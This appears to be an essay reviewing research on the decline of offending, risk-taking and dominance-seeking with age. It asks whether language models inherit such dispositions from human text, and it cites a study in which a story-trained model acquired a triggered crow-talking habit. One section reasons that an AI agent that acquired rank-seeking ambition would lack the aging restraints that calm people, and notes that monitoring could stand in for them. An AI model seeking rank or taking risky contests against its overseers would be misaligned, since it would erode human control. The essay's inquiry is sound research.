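# The Decline of Risk-Taking and Dominance-Seeking with Age, and Whether Language Models Imitate It

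## What changes with age, and why it matters for a model trained on human writing

In many societies, serious offending, self-reported risk-taking and some forms of open rivalry are highest in youth. *Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (2023) combined 26 longitudinal samples, covering 187,733 people in 19 countries, and found that people describe themselves as less willing to take risks as they get older, both in general and in matters of money, driving, recreation, work and health. The size of the drop varied considerably between samples. Arrest rates for murder in the United States still peaked in the teenage years in 2024, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Homicide Age-Crime Curve*. Outside the United States, offending mostly peaks after adolescence and spreads over more of adult life, according to *International and Historical Variation in the Age-Crime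 Curve* (2025), a review of historical and cross-national records.

Researchers dispute why risk-taking and dominance-seeking decline with age. Possible causes include physical aging, taking on jobs and children, and having less time left to live. The old and the young in any given year also belong to different generations, which may explain some of the difference between them.

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude, learns from text written by people of nearly all ages. Some of the limits on a person's ambition come from changes in their body and life as they grow older. A model has no hormone levels that fall, never becomes a parent or retires, and after release stays the same until its developer trains it again. If a model picks up human ambition from human text, it is unclear which stage of life that ambition would reflect, or whether anything in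 the model would limit it as aging does in people.

The question matters only if models take on dispositions from the people in their training text, and there is some evidence that they do. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a model trained on stories in which helpful, friendly characters start talking about crows when something triggers them. The model then did the same as an assistant. The result is more informative because the habit is so odd that the assistant could hardly have picked it up anywhere but the stories. However, a drive for rank is a much broader disposition than a habit of talking about crows, and this result doesn't show whether it would carry over in the same way.

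### Offending, risk and rank

At 20, an imaginary man born in 1956 drives too fast, has been arrested once for fighting, and rates his willingness to take risks at 8 on a scale of 0 to 10. He badly wants people to listen to him, but nobody does. At 45, he runs a department of sixty people. He has not broken a law in two decades, rates himself at 5, talks over people in meetings, and is trying to get the next promotion. At 70, he is retired and rates himself at 3. He has no authority over anyone, though old colleagues still call him for advice.

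Whether this man's "dominance" fell between 20 and 45 depends on the measure. He stopped fighting, but he became more assertive, held a higher rank, and wanted to rise about as much as before. A claim that people mellow with age can be true of some of these measures but not others.

Offending means breaking the criminal law, and researchers learn about it mostly from arrests, convictions and confidential questionnaires. Arrest counts depend on what the police do as well as on what offenders do.

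Risk-taking needs more care because researchers have measured it in ways that barely agree. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, sorted 358 measures into groups. In propensity measures, people rate how willing they are to take risks, in general or in one area of life. The man's 8, 5 and 3 are such ratings, and risk-taking propensity here always means a self-rating of this kind. In frequency measures, people report how often they do particular things, such as how many times they drank alcohol in the past week. In behavioural measures, people make choices with real or imaginary money at stake. In a common one, the player pumps up a simulated balloon, earning a little with each pump but losing the balloon's earnings if it bursts.

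The correlation between measures from different groups averaged about 0.1 or less, and at 0.1 a person's score on one measure accounts for only about one per cent of the variation in the other. Age differences also depend on the type of measure. Tisdall, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of Age Differences in Risk Preference, Impulsivity, and Self-Control*, tested 148 people aged 16 to 81. Older participants scored lower in their own reports and in those of people who knew them, but age mostly made no difference in the tasks. So the imaginary man could drop from 8 to 3 on the questionnaire and still pump the balloon about as often at 70 as he did at 20. Experimenters can give a language model the questionnaire or the balloon task, but they have no reason to assume in advance that the two will agree any better for a model than for a person.

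Most of this research distinguishes between two kinds of rank, dominance and prestige. The anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White drew the distinction, and *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* sets it out. Dominance is rank that a person gains or holds through threat, force or control over others, for instance by withholding something they need. Prestige is rank that others grant freely, out of respect or admiration, often because the person knows or can do something they would like to learn. A department head who can sack people has some dominance, while a pensioner whom former colleagues still call for advice has only prestige.

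Psychologists also use "dominance" for a personality trait, covering people who are assertive, forceful and self-confident, while other researchers use it for whoever keeps winning one-on-one contests, as *Subclinical Primary Psychopathy, but Not Physical Formidability or Attractiveness, Predicts Conversational Dominance* critically notes. The difference matters when interpreting changes with age. A meta-analysis of 92 samples by Roberts and colleagues, summarised in *Within-Trait Heterogeneity in Age Group Differences in Personality Domains and Facets*, found that the trait of "social dominance" rises until middle age and then levels off. This finding is about assertiveness rather than coercion, so it doesn't show that people grow more threatening into their forties, and it is compatible with a fall in fighting.

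The status motive is the wish for higher rank, whether through dominance or prestige, and is distinct from the rank a person already holds. At 20, the imaginary man badly wanted rank but had none. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025) separately measures how much people want status, how much they feel they have, and how assertively they behave. In the paper, "status" means only respect and admiration, so its measure of wanting status covers just the prestige half of the motive. Without separate measures, a drop in status-seeking at 60 is hard to interpret, because the person may want status less or may already have the status he wanted.

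Questionnaires can also measure the two routes separately. *Dominance and Prestige Motivations to Lead in Adolescence* (Tackett, Brandes and colleagues, 2025) used a scale with people aged 13 to 23 on which "I think I would enjoy having authority over other people" counts towards dominance and "I would like an important job where people look up to me" counts towards prestige. The dominance item is milder than the definition of dominance, since many people would enjoy authority without ever frightening anyone. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that someone would like being in charge than that they would coerce others.

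### Age, period and cohort

Even with a good measure, comparing old people with young people does not show what ageing does. *Mental health over the life course* repeats a much-quoted conversation from Suzuki that illustrates why. An older worker complains of feeling tired and blames getting old. A junior colleague, who is exhausted too, wonders whether the cause is stress, since business is down this year. The older worker replies that young people these days are quick to whine and that his own generation was not like that.

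An age effect is a difference due to how old people are. A period effect is due to the year of measurement and can affect everyone at once. A cohort effect is due to when people were born. All three can affect risk-taking. In *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2015) cite evidence that people who experienced the Great Depression take fewer financial risks than people who did not, which is a cohort effect. Their example of a period effect is the German football team's unexpectedly good World Cup in 2006, which improved Germans' economic expectations.

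A single survey can't separate the effects of age from those of birth year, because age equals the year of measurement minus the year of birth. A survey in 2026 would compare a 70-year-old man born in 1956 with a 45-year-old born in 1981 and a 20-year-old born in 2006, but it would not show what the 70-year-old was like at 20. If the 20-year-old is bolder, that may be because boldness fades with age, or because people born in 2006 are bolder than people born in 1956 ever were.

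More surveys alone cannot separate the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth. Suppose that willingness to take risks changes by *a* for each year of age, by *p* for each calendar year and by *c* for each later year of birth. One survey comparing people a year apart in age gives *a* − *c*, because the older person was also born a year earlier. Following the same people for a year gives *a* + *p*. Comparing this year's 20-year-olds with last year's gives *p* + *c*, which adds no information because it equals (*a* + *p*) − (*a* − *c*). Adding any amount to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

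Separating the effect of age from those of birth year and calendar year requires an assumption. Dohmen and colleagues assumed that booms and slumps are the main reason risk attitudes shift from year to year, so they replaced the calendar year with the economy's growth rate. Unlike the calendar year, the growth rate is not simply the sum of a person's birth year and age. They found that willingness to take risks falls in a roughly straight line until about 65 and more gently after that. If some other influence had been pushing everyone steadily towards caution over the same years, they would have mistaken its effect for ageing. The bend at 65 is better supported than the slope, because no steady trend across calendar years or birth years could produce a bend.

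In 2024, arrests in the United States peaked at age 32, but *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* (2025) still found that within recent birth cohorts, most types of offending declined after the teenage years. Today's teenagers offend less than earlier ones did, and *The International Youth Crime Drop* (Oberwittler and Svensson, 2025) reports that youth crime and other risky behaviour have declined considerably over the past 20 to 30 years.

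Each text also has a date, and its author has a birth year. Much of the text on the web comes from the past three decades, so a model that resembled people in their twenties might reflect their generation rather than their age.

### How a language model is trained

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They feed it an enormous body of books, articles, code and forum posts, cut into short pieces. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting text well requires an understanding of people. In one of its examples, an Anthropic base model completes a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague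 David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. David has been after the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. The story doesn't mention anyone's age, but few readers would assume David is 16 or 85.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. In its example, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona, because the tone changes but the values do not. A base model can continue text in many personas.

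Post-training turns the base model into an assistant with a consistent character. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they prefer. Its replies also become more alike. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models continue online discussions in far more varied ways than the assistants made from them.

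Researchers have not settled how much of the assistant's character comes from post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a persona that the base model could already produce. As one sign of this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and found that directions from early in the first stage of training could still push the finished assistant towards those traits. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and Anthropic's *persona selection model* page raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like.

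### Three candidate answers

A model may have a typical age. If so, the levels of risk-taking and dominance-seeking it learned in training would match those of people at one stage of life, such as their late thirties, whatever the topic or measure.

A model might instead reproduce a mixture of ages. Its behaviour would vary as it does across many writers and characters, with each age weighted by how likely it is in the context. A question about a skateboarding injury would tend to bring out the dispositions of younger people than a question about pensions would, even if neither mentioned an age.

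A model may also have no age in this sense. It might be as careful with money as a 70-year-old, as assertive as a 45-year-old and uninterested in promotion, a combination that no age group shows. Post-training could produce such a profile by setting each disposition separately, for reasons unrelated to aging.

The answer may differ between a base model and the assistant made from it, and an average score is not enough to determine it. Suppose a model gave the imaginary man's answers at 20, 45 and 70 (8, 5 and 3) equally often. Its mean would be 5.3, close to his answer at 45, even though two-thirds of its answers matched the other two ages. To tell a typical age from a mixture, an experimenter has to check how the answers are spread and whether they change with the context.

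## Theories of why risk-taking and rivalry decline with age

Theorists disagree about why men fight less at 45 than at 20. Older men may be physically slower, they may have jobs and families they could lose if convicted of a crime, or they may already have won the things young men fight over. These explanations are hard to tell apart for most people because bodies, careers, families and the time left to live all change over the same decades. They lead to quite different expectations about an agent, such as a language model, that has none of these.

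Nearly all of the theories began as explanations of crime or teenage recklessness, so they address why a man stops fighting more fully than why he still wants a promotion at 45.

### Age as a direct cause

In *Age and the Explanation of Crime* (1983), the criminologists Travis Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson argued that crime has much the same age distribution across a broad range of social conditions, and that the social theories of their day could not explain this pattern.

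*Examining the stability and change in age-crime relation in South Korea, 1980–2019* summarises Hirschi and Gottfredson's view that age itself, presumably acting through biological maturation, explains why offending peaks and then declines. Their view can be compared with the idea that young men give up crime because they start work. If that were true, offending should peak earlier in a town where boys start work at 14 than in one where they start at 22. If it peaks at the same age in both towns, starting work does not cause the decline. Poverty may still lead more people to offend at every age, but that would not explain why offending rises and falls with age.

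Hirschi and Gottfredson (1986), in *Distinction Between Crime and Criminality*, separated criminality, meaning the personality traits that make deviant behaviour likely, from crime, meaning the acts. Other criminologists had argued that a job, a girlfriend, a home or children make a young man less criminal in character. Hirschi and Gottfredson thought that the traits stay the same as he ages, whatever his situation, and that he acts on them less often because of biological changes such as a loss of physical energy.

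In *Age, Crime, and Social Explanation*, Greenberg (1985) had already criticized the 1983 article. He credited it with looking at the whole lifespan instead of only the transition out of adolescence. But he found its claims overstated and parts of its logic flawed, and he disputed its reading of how the age pattern varies between offences, social groups and countries. He also defended two theories the article had dismissed. Strain theory holds that people offend when they can't get what they want by legitimate means, and control theory holds that ties to other people and institutions keep them from offending. Greenberg thought that familiar sociological ideas like these could explain much of the variation in the age distribution of crime.

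Later evidence has favoured Greenberg on whether offending follows the same age pattern everywhere. It has peaked in the late teens in many Western countries, but it peaks later in some other places, such as Taiwan. A decline at some point in adulthood is a safer generalisation than a fixed curve, and a direct effect of age could still produce it. Even a universal decline wouldn't prove a biological cause, because nearly every society gives adults more responsibility than teenagers, and more to lose, so a social cause could be universal too. According to ASU News' *Age and the decline in crime*, the claim that age has a direct effect had stood largely unchallenged for 30 years when Sweeten, Piquero and Steinberg tested it using seven years of data on 1,300 serious juvenile offenders.

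### Reward and self-control in the adolescent brain

The psychologists Laurence Steinberg and B. J. Casey each proposed a more detailed biological account. *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking* (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013) describes two brain systems that mature at different times. One responds to incentives and lies mainly in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The other restrains impulses and lies mainly in the outer part of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal and anterior cingulate regions. In the middle of adolescence, the incentive system already responds strongly to rewards while the control system is still developing, so a 16-year-old is strongly tempted by a dare before he has an adult's ability to refuse it.

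Steinberg argues that sensitivity to reward rises around puberty and then falls, while self-control keeps improving. Casey argues only that the reward system matures earlier than self-control, which later catches up. Both theories predict that a 30-year-old takes fewer risks than a 16-year-old. But under Casey's theory, the 30-year-old may want the thrill as much as ever and be better at resisting it, so measures of what people want and of what they do could show different trends with age.

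The model depends on the two systems interacting. A teenager who is both sensitive to reward and poor at self-control should take more risks than we would expect from either trait alone. *Behavioral Control and Reward Sensitivity in Adolescents’ Risk Taking Behavior* notes that there is little evidence for this interaction in adolescents' actual behavior, although several brain studies have found that the two systems develop at different times.

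If self-control has caught up by the early or middle twenties, the model also can't explain why self-rated willingness to take risks kept falling until about 65 in Dohmen and colleagues' data. Its defenders can fairly answer that they set out to explain only adolescence. In that case, the model explains why risk-taking peaks, but the long decline afterwards needs another explanation.

### Adult roles and something to lose

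Moffitt (1993), in *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior*, proposed that two kinds of offender make up the age-crime curve. She was trying to reconcile two facts that seem to conflict. Some people behave antisocially with remarkable consistency from early childhood into adult life, yet the share of people who behave antisocially rises almost tenfold in adolescence and then drops back.

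About 5 per cent of males offend at every stage of life. Moffitt traced their behaviour to subtle problems in the developing nervous system, which show up as a difficult temperament or poor verbal skills. These problems often improve in a patient, well-resourced family, but in a harsh or chaotic one, parents and later teachers react badly to the child, and his behaviour gets worse. Over the years he loses the schooling and friendships that might have helped him change.

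For the much larger group, who offend only as teenagers, Moffitt proposed a cause that comes and goes with age. Better nutrition and health care had brought biological maturity forward by about three-tenths of a year per decade, while modern economies delayed the start of working life. The result is a "maturity gap" of five to ten years, in which young people have adult bodies but can't have the adult lives they want. In most American states at the time, they could not drive before 16, vote before 18 or buy alcohol before 21.

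The persistent offenders seem to have escaped the gap. They have money, cars and sexual experience, and they appear to answer to nobody, so other teenagers copy them. Moffitt compared this to monkeys that get a share of ripe fruit by imitating the calls of birds that are better at finding it. Teenagers do not need to be friends with the offenders to copy them, because they can watch from a distance. A furious parent or a police warning, which looks like punishment to an adult, then rewards the behaviour because it proves independence.

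Adult roles eventually close the gap. The former teenager can earn his own money and make his own decisions, so he has less reason to offend. Offending also has worse consequences than before, since an arrest record limits his choice of jobs and a bar fight may count against him as a parent. Most of this group had ordinary childhoods and adequate schooling, which makes it easier for them to take up a conventional life. Addiction, a prison sentence or an early pregnancy delays this change, and Moffitt called these events "snares".

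In this theory, teenagers break the law to get mature status, "with its consequent power and privilege". They may still want status when they stop offending, because they stop once they have a legal way to get it. *Male antisocial behaviour in adolescence and beyond* (Moffitt, 2018) reports that the adolescence-limited boys in a New Zealand birth cohort were willing to dominate others if necessary to get ahead. The imaginary man fits this theory well, since he gave up fighting and now runs a department of sixty people. A fall in offending with age is therefore weak evidence that ambition also falls.

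Critics have mostly challenged the theory's division of offenders into two groups. *Research Review*, a 2013 evaluation of the theory, points to a third group, whose severe conduct problems start early and end in adolescence. In the New Zealand cohort, this "recovery" group was as large as the persistent one. The sociologist Robert Sampson and the criminologist John Laub raised a more basic objection. They found that offending eventually fell even among the boys whose childhoods suggested they were likely to become persistent offenders.

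Moffitt replied that illness, prison and early death remove many persistent offenders from crime records, which makes the remaining ones look as if they had reformed. She had also answered that by "persistent" she meant offending more than other people of the same age, not offending at a constant rate. Sampson and Laub (2005) accepted this in *A Life-Course View of the Development of Crime*, but thought it left little to distinguish her group from the "chronic offenders" of earlier criminologists. The dispute weakened the typology more than the idea of a maturity gap. Moffitt cites a survey of 6,500 young Americans in which teenagers with a wider gap between physical development and autonomy used more drugs and engaged in more minor delinquency, but were not more violent. She now adds a gap in brain maturity to the causes, so her theory and the dual-systems model are no longer strict rivals.

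Sampson and Laub's own theory starts from the idea that people are more likely to commit crimes when their ties to society are weak, and it doesn't need types of offender. The ties that matter most change with age, from parents in childhood to school and friends in adolescence, and then to marriage, work and military service. A change in these ties can alter the course of a person's life, and Sampson and Laub called such changes turning points.

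Marriage is the example Sampson and Laub worked out most fully. It can cut a man off from his old companions. His wife keeps an eye on his drinking, and evenings he used to spend on the street now have a routine. He gains support and new relationships, and may begin to think of himself as a family man instead of a hell-raiser. Many of the men they interviewed never decided to reform. Before they noticed, they had put so much into a marriage or a job that they didn't want to risk losing it. Sampson and Laub call this "desistance by default".

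One objection is that calmer men are more likely to marry, so marriage may be a sign that a man is settling down rather than the cause. Sampson and Laub first compared each man with himself and found that men were less likely to commit crimes while married than while unmarried. Fixed differences between men therefore cannot explain the result, but a man might still marry when he was already changing.

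They therefore estimated each man's chance of being married in each year from his history of crime, work, military service, children and earlier marriages, along with about twenty childhood and family measures. They then gave more weight to men whose actual marital status was unlikely according to that estimate. Among 100 men who each have an 80 per cent chance of being married, about 80 will be married, and each of them counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, men. The 20 or so who are not married each count as 1/0.2, or 5. Each group then has a total weight of about 100, so the two count equally, as they would on average if a coin toss had decided who married.

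With this weighting, marriage was associated with an average reduction of 35 per cent in the probability of crime among 52 men tracked from age 17 to 70. The result held among nearly 500 men between the ages of 17 and 32. The method can only balance measured factors, and the records don't show whether a man had privately resolved to change. Sampson and Laub argue that an unmeasured factor would need an implausibly large effect to overturn the result. All the men came from one group of Boston boys first studied in the 1940s, so the effect may be larger or smaller in marriages today.

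The analysis treats marriage as a state that a man can enter and leave. If his wife's supervision helps restrain him, the restraint should weaken when the marriage ends. Sampson and Laub also concluded that age has a direct effect, alongside the effects of social ties such as marriage. They had earlier criticised Hirschi and Gottfredson, but came to see "the overwhelming power of age" in their own data.

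### Competition for mates and rank

In *Competitiveness, Risk Taking, and Violence* (1985), the evolutionary psychologists Margo Wilson and Martin Daly used sexual selection to explain why young men in particular are drawn to danger, a pattern they called "the young male syndrome". Over human evolution, some men fathered many children and others none, and the number of children varied more among men than among women. A man on course to have no children had little to lose from a dangerous contest that might win him rank or a mate. Natural selection would then favour a psychology that makes men most competitive at the ages when rank and mates are still to be won, and also when their circumstances suggest that they are losing.

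Wilson and Daly illustrated this with Detroit's 1972 homicides. Killers and victims were demographically similar, and young, unmarried and unemployed men were greatly over-represented among both. They suggested that many, perhaps most, of the killings grew out of competition for status. A man who backed down from an insult in front of his friends would lose standing with them, so neither side would give way.

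The idea is part of life-history theory, which studies how organisms divide limited time and energy between growing, finding mates and raising young. As people age, they have more invested in children and allies, and less to gain from winning another mate. Part of the logic can be simplified to an inequality, though it isn't Wilson and Daly's own formula. A contest is worth entering if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *G* is the gain from winning and *H* is what the person already has and would lose. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *G* is 10. At 20 a man has little, say an *H* of 2, and the contest is worth entering because 3 is more than 1.4. At 45 his *H* is 20, and the same contest isn't worth entering even if he is as competitive by temperament as he was at 20, because 3 is less than 14.

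Moffitt's teenagers who grow up to have "something to lose" and Sampson and Laub's men who have invested in a marriage fit the same inequality. This is a problem for Wilson and Daly, because the social theories also predict that single, jobless young men will be over-represented. The evolutionary account adds an explanation of why rank should matter enough to fight over, but the Detroit figures alone can't show that it is right.

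Another difficulty for the evolutionary explanation is that the general relationship between age and crime holds for both sexes, as Moffitt notes. The wide spread in men's reproductive success may explain why men commit far more violence than women, but it doesn't by itself explain why women's offending also falls with age. An evolutionary theorist can reply that young women compete for mates too, usually by less dangerous means. That is plausible, but it explains the age pattern by something both sexes share rather than by anything peculiar to males.

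### Time left to live

The psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory holds that people's goals change because of how much time they expect to have left, not because of age itself. People who expect a long future pursue long-term goals, such as learning, meeting useful people and building a career. When they feel that time is short, they turn to what is emotionally meaningful now, above all the company of people they already love. Old people usually have less time left, so the change looks like an effect of ageing. If the theory is right, the same change should appear in young people whose time is running out, and it should reverse in old people who gain time.

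Experimenters can test this by changing the time horizon a person imagines without changing the person's age. In *Choosing Social Partners* (1990), Fredrickson and Carstensen asked people to imagine they had a free half hour and wanted to spend it with someone. They could choose an immediate family member, a writer whose book they had just read, or a recent acquaintance they seemed to have a lot in common with. Older people tended to choose the family member, while younger people showed no such preference. When asked to imagine they were about to move across the country alone, younger people also preferred family.

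Fung, Carstensen and Lutz tested the effect of a longer time horizon in *Influence of Time on Social Preferences* (1999). When they asked people to imagine that a new medical advance would give them about 20 more years of reasonably healthy life, the older participants no longer preferred familiar company.

The second experiment is more convincing. Somebody who is about to move away from his family has a particular reason to want to see them, whatever he feels about time in general. An extra 20 years of life involves no such separation, so the result is harder to explain without the time horizon. In both experiments, however, people answered questions about an imaginary half-hour, and the researchers measured the choice of social partners, not dominance, the status motive or risk-taking.

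People with less time ahead might be expected to care less about rank, because the benefits of climbing a hierarchy usually come later. El Khawli, Keller and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to the workplace in *Suppress to get along*, drawing on Carstensen's theory among others. They expected older workers, with retirement in sight, to put less effort into growth and so to strive less for status. In diaries that 291 Dutch workers kept over 15 working days, age was linked, through a weaker orientation towards growth, to weaker status motives and a weaker wish to get along with colleagues. The second finding is compatible with Carstensen's theory if older workers find closeness at home, but it means that they were not simply replacing rivalry with harmony at work. The diaries can't rule out a cohort effect, and growth orientation is not the same as a sense of time left, so they do not show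 that having less time ahead weakened these motives.

A short time horizon could also increase risk-taking and rivalry. In a 1997 study of Chicago neighbourhoods, Wilson and Daly found the highest homicide rates where life expectancy was lowest, even after excluding homicides from the life expectancy figures. They argued that people who can't count on a long future have reason to take what they can get now. Carstensen used a short expected future to explain why older people turn towards family, while Wilson and Daly used it to explain violence among young men. The difference may depend on what a person still lacks. A 75-year-old with a family and a finished career can enjoy what he has, while a 19-year-old who has neither and expects a short life must win something soon or not at all. Nobody has shown that this explanation is right, and it isn't safe to assume that a shorter horizon generally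 makes people calmer.

### An agent without a life course

The theorists made claims only about people, so any prediction about an agent with no ageing body, family, career or expected death is an inference from the mechanisms they proposed. The predictions cover whether such an agent would develop a taste for risk or rivalry by itself, and whether anything would reduce that taste if it had somehow acquired the drive of a 20-year-old man. Only the second column of the table contains the theorists' own claims.

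| Theory | Theorists' claim about people | Author's inference: would the drive arise by itself? | Author's inference: would a drive already present fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of age (Hirschi and Gottfredson) | Traits stay stable, and biological change reduces offending | No prediction, since the theory concerns the decline | No, because the body that slows people down is missing |
| Dual systems (Steinberg, Casey) | Reward sensitivity matures before self-control | Only if the agent's design or training made it sensitive to reward and poor at restraint | Only if something improved its restraint or weakened its response to reward |
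| Maturity gap (Moffitt) | Teenagers offend to gain adult status and stop when they get it by other means | No, unless the agent wanted privileges that it was able to use but did not have | The rule-breaking would fall once it had the privileges, but the wish for status might not |
| Turning points (Sampson and Laub) | Marriage, work and other ties restrain people | Weak ties would leave it unrestrained but would not supply a motive | Only while supervision or commitments were in place |
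| Young male syndrome (Wilson and Daly) | Risky competition pays most when mates and rank are still to be won | No, because it has no evolutionary history of competing for mates | No, unless it came to hold something it would not want to lose |
| Socioemotional selectivity (Carstensen) | Long horizons favour future gains, and short ones favour emotional meaning | A long horizon would favour preparation for the future, though not necessarily rivalry | No, unless it expected an ending |

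Most of the theories imply that a language-model agent has no drive of its own and doesn't go through the changes that calm most young men as they age. The lack of those changes would matter little if the agent had no ambition, but if it had acquired a young man's ambition from elsewhere, they would not be there to reduce it.

Some of those changes have substitutes. A wife's supervision restrains a man partly because she is his wife, but monitoring and routine can exist without a marriage. Sampson and Laub describe marriage as a continuing state, not a single event, so monitoring an agent should likewise work for as long as it continues. Other restraints, such as the loss of physical energy, have no obvious counterpart. That loss would hardly matter even to a human offender who works online, since, as Moffitt points out, internet crime needs neither strength nor proximity.

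Under the inequality for risky contests, whether a contest is worth entering depends heavily on what the agent values. If the agent has nothing it would mind losing, *H* is zero, and any contest with some chance of a gain is worth entering. No contest is worth entering if the agent does not care about rank or victory, because *G* is then zero. Having no family or career lowers *H* but does not determine *G*. An agent that wanted rank and owned nothing would therefore be in the position of Wilson and Daly's young men, but would not grow out of it with age.

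Carstensen's theory is the easiest of the six to test on a language model, because the cause it proposes is a belief about how much time one has left. An experimenter can describe a 25-year-old with six months to live and a 75-year-old with 20 healthy years ahead, then ask the model to choose for each. Choices that tracked the time left and ignored the stated age would match the human experiments. They would show how the model expects people to behave, which might differ from how the model itself behaves when given no age or deadline.

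## Arrest records and long-term studies of offenders

An age-crime curve shows how the rate of offending or arrest changes with age. Researchers draw one from police records by dividing the number of arrests at each age by the number of people of that age. Without this step, 40-year-olds would look more prone to crime in a country that has many of them. To compare years or countries with different amounts of crime, researchers often convert the rates into shares by dividing each age group's rate by the sum of all the rates. If three age groups have 60, 30 and 10 arrests per 1,000 people, their shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and these shares would be the same if all three rates were ten times lower. But because shares must add up to 100 per cent, a fall in the teenage arrest rate raises the adult share even if the adult rate doesn't change.

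The classic age-crime curve climbs steeply to a peak in the late teens, falls quickly through the twenties and then declines slowly for the rest of life. It describes a population, and individuals don't have to follow it. The rate can fall between 20 and 30 because fewer people offend, because those who still offend do so less often, or both. The curve could slope down smoothly even if every offender stopped abruptly, as long as they stopped at different ages.

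### What it means for the curve to be constant

Hirschi and Gottfredson argued that the curve is much the same everywhere, which could mean that it follows the same formula everywhere or that the formula's parameters are also the same. A gamma curve, a standard statistical formula for things that rise quickly and tail off slowly, illustrates the difference. If offending starts at age 10, the rate at age *a* is proportional to (*a* − 10)^(*k* − 1) × *e*^(−(*a* − 10)/*s*), where the parameters are the shape *k* and the scale *s*, in years. The first part grows with age and the second shrinks, so the rate rises to a peak at age 10 + (*k* − 1) × *s* and then falls. With a shape of 3 and a scale of 4 years, offending peaks at 18. With the same shape and a scale of 8 years, it peaks at 26 and the curve is twice as spread out.

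The claim that offending changes with age in the same way everywhere has a strict reading, in which the parameters of the age curve are constant and offending peaks at about the same age in every country and decade. On a looser reading, one formula fits everywhere but its parameters vary. American arrests for serious offences between 1952 and 1987 fit the looser reading better, because the parameters changed with the year and the offence while the formula kept the same mathematical form.

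The looser reading can be true without supporting Hirschi and Gottfredson's explanation. If biological maturation sets the age at which people stop offending, that age, and therefore the curve's parameters, should not vary much between countries or decades. The formula alone is little evidence of a cause, because many things that people start at different ages and gradually give up would have a curve of this general shape.

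### Later peaks outside the West

The strict reading has found little support outside Western countries. *Age and its relation to crime in Taiwan and the United States* (2017) found that Taiwan's age patterns differed robustly from both the American ones and the teenage peak that Hirschi and Gottfredson expected. The same research group then found patterns similar to Taiwan's in India (Steffensmeier, Lu and Kumar, 2019, *Age-crime relation in India*) and South Korea (Steffensmeier, Lu and Na, 2020, *Age and Crime in South Korea*). Arrests in Botswana also look more like those in Taiwan and South Korea than like the classic curve, according to *Age and the distribution of crime in Botswana, Africa*.

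The South Korean figures are the most detailed. In *Examining the stability and change in age-crime relation in South Korea, 1980–2019*, the sociologist Yunmei Lu calculated arrest rates for eight age groups between 15 and 54. The table shows the age group with the highest rate in each of two periods, and the age at which the rate had fallen to half its peak.

| Offence | Peak age, 1980–84 | Peak age, 2010–14 | Age at half the peak rate, 2010–14 |
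|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and robbery | 15–19 | 15–19 | 20–24 |
| Homicide | 25–29 | 45–49 | 55 or later |
| Assault | 35–39 | 45–49 | 55 or later |
| Fraud | 35–39 | 45–49 | 55 or later |

South Korean arrests for assault peak in the late forties, which a loss of physical energy can hardly explain. Police leniency might explain it, if South Korean police send home 16-year-olds whom American police would arrest. But arrests for theft follow the classic pattern and peak early, so the police would have to be lenient about fights and not about shoplifting. That is possible but needs separate evidence.

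One unusually violent generation could also produce a late peak for a while. The homicide figures partly fit this explanation, because people aged 25 to 29 in the early 1980s were 45 to 49 in the early 2000s, when the peak had moved to that age group. By 2010–14, those people were over 50, but the peak was still at 45 to 49. Lu also found that most of the curves remained far from the Western pattern after she adjusted for calendar year and birth cohort.

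*International and Historical Variation in the Age-Crime Curve* reports that in most of the societies it reviewed, far fewer than half of teenagers broke the law, while adult crime was often common and serious. It attributes the differences to what each society expects of people at each stage of life, how closely it supervises them, and what opportunities and stresses they meet. This explanation is more plausible than a purely biological one, since there is no reason to think South Koreans mature 30 years later than Americans. It is also harder to refute, because almost any two countries differ somewhat in expectations or supervision. The researchers would have a stronger case if they predicted the peak age in a new country from its customs before looking at its arrests.

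### The fall in youth crime

The American curve, on which Hirschi and Gottfredson relied, has changed too. *The End of the Age-Crime Curve?* (2024) compared arrests of men and boys in 1985 and 2019, and found that the peak age for arrests overall had risen from around 18 to 27. By 2024, the peak age of arrest was 32.

*Has Postponed Entry into Adult Roles Modified U.S. Age-Crime Curves?* (2025) looked at several offences between 1980 and 2019 and found that arrests still peaked in the late teens, although the curves for minor offences had become more symmetrical. The disagreement may come from adding all offences together. Minor offences make up most arrests, so they can pull the overall peak into the late twenties while serious offences still peak in the teens. The peak is also a poor summary of a flat curve, because if arrest rates are nearly level between 18 and 35, a small change at either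 end can move the peak by ten years.

*The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* found that arrests for murder, robbery, rape and car theft in 2024 still peaked near their historical ages, while arrests for aggravated assault, burglary and other theft peaked later than they used to. Violence therefore does not follow a single age pattern, even within one country. The pattern for murder also differs between groups. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Homicide Age-Crime Curve* found that involvement in homicide peaks considerably later among non-Hispanic White Americans than among Black and Hispanic Americans.

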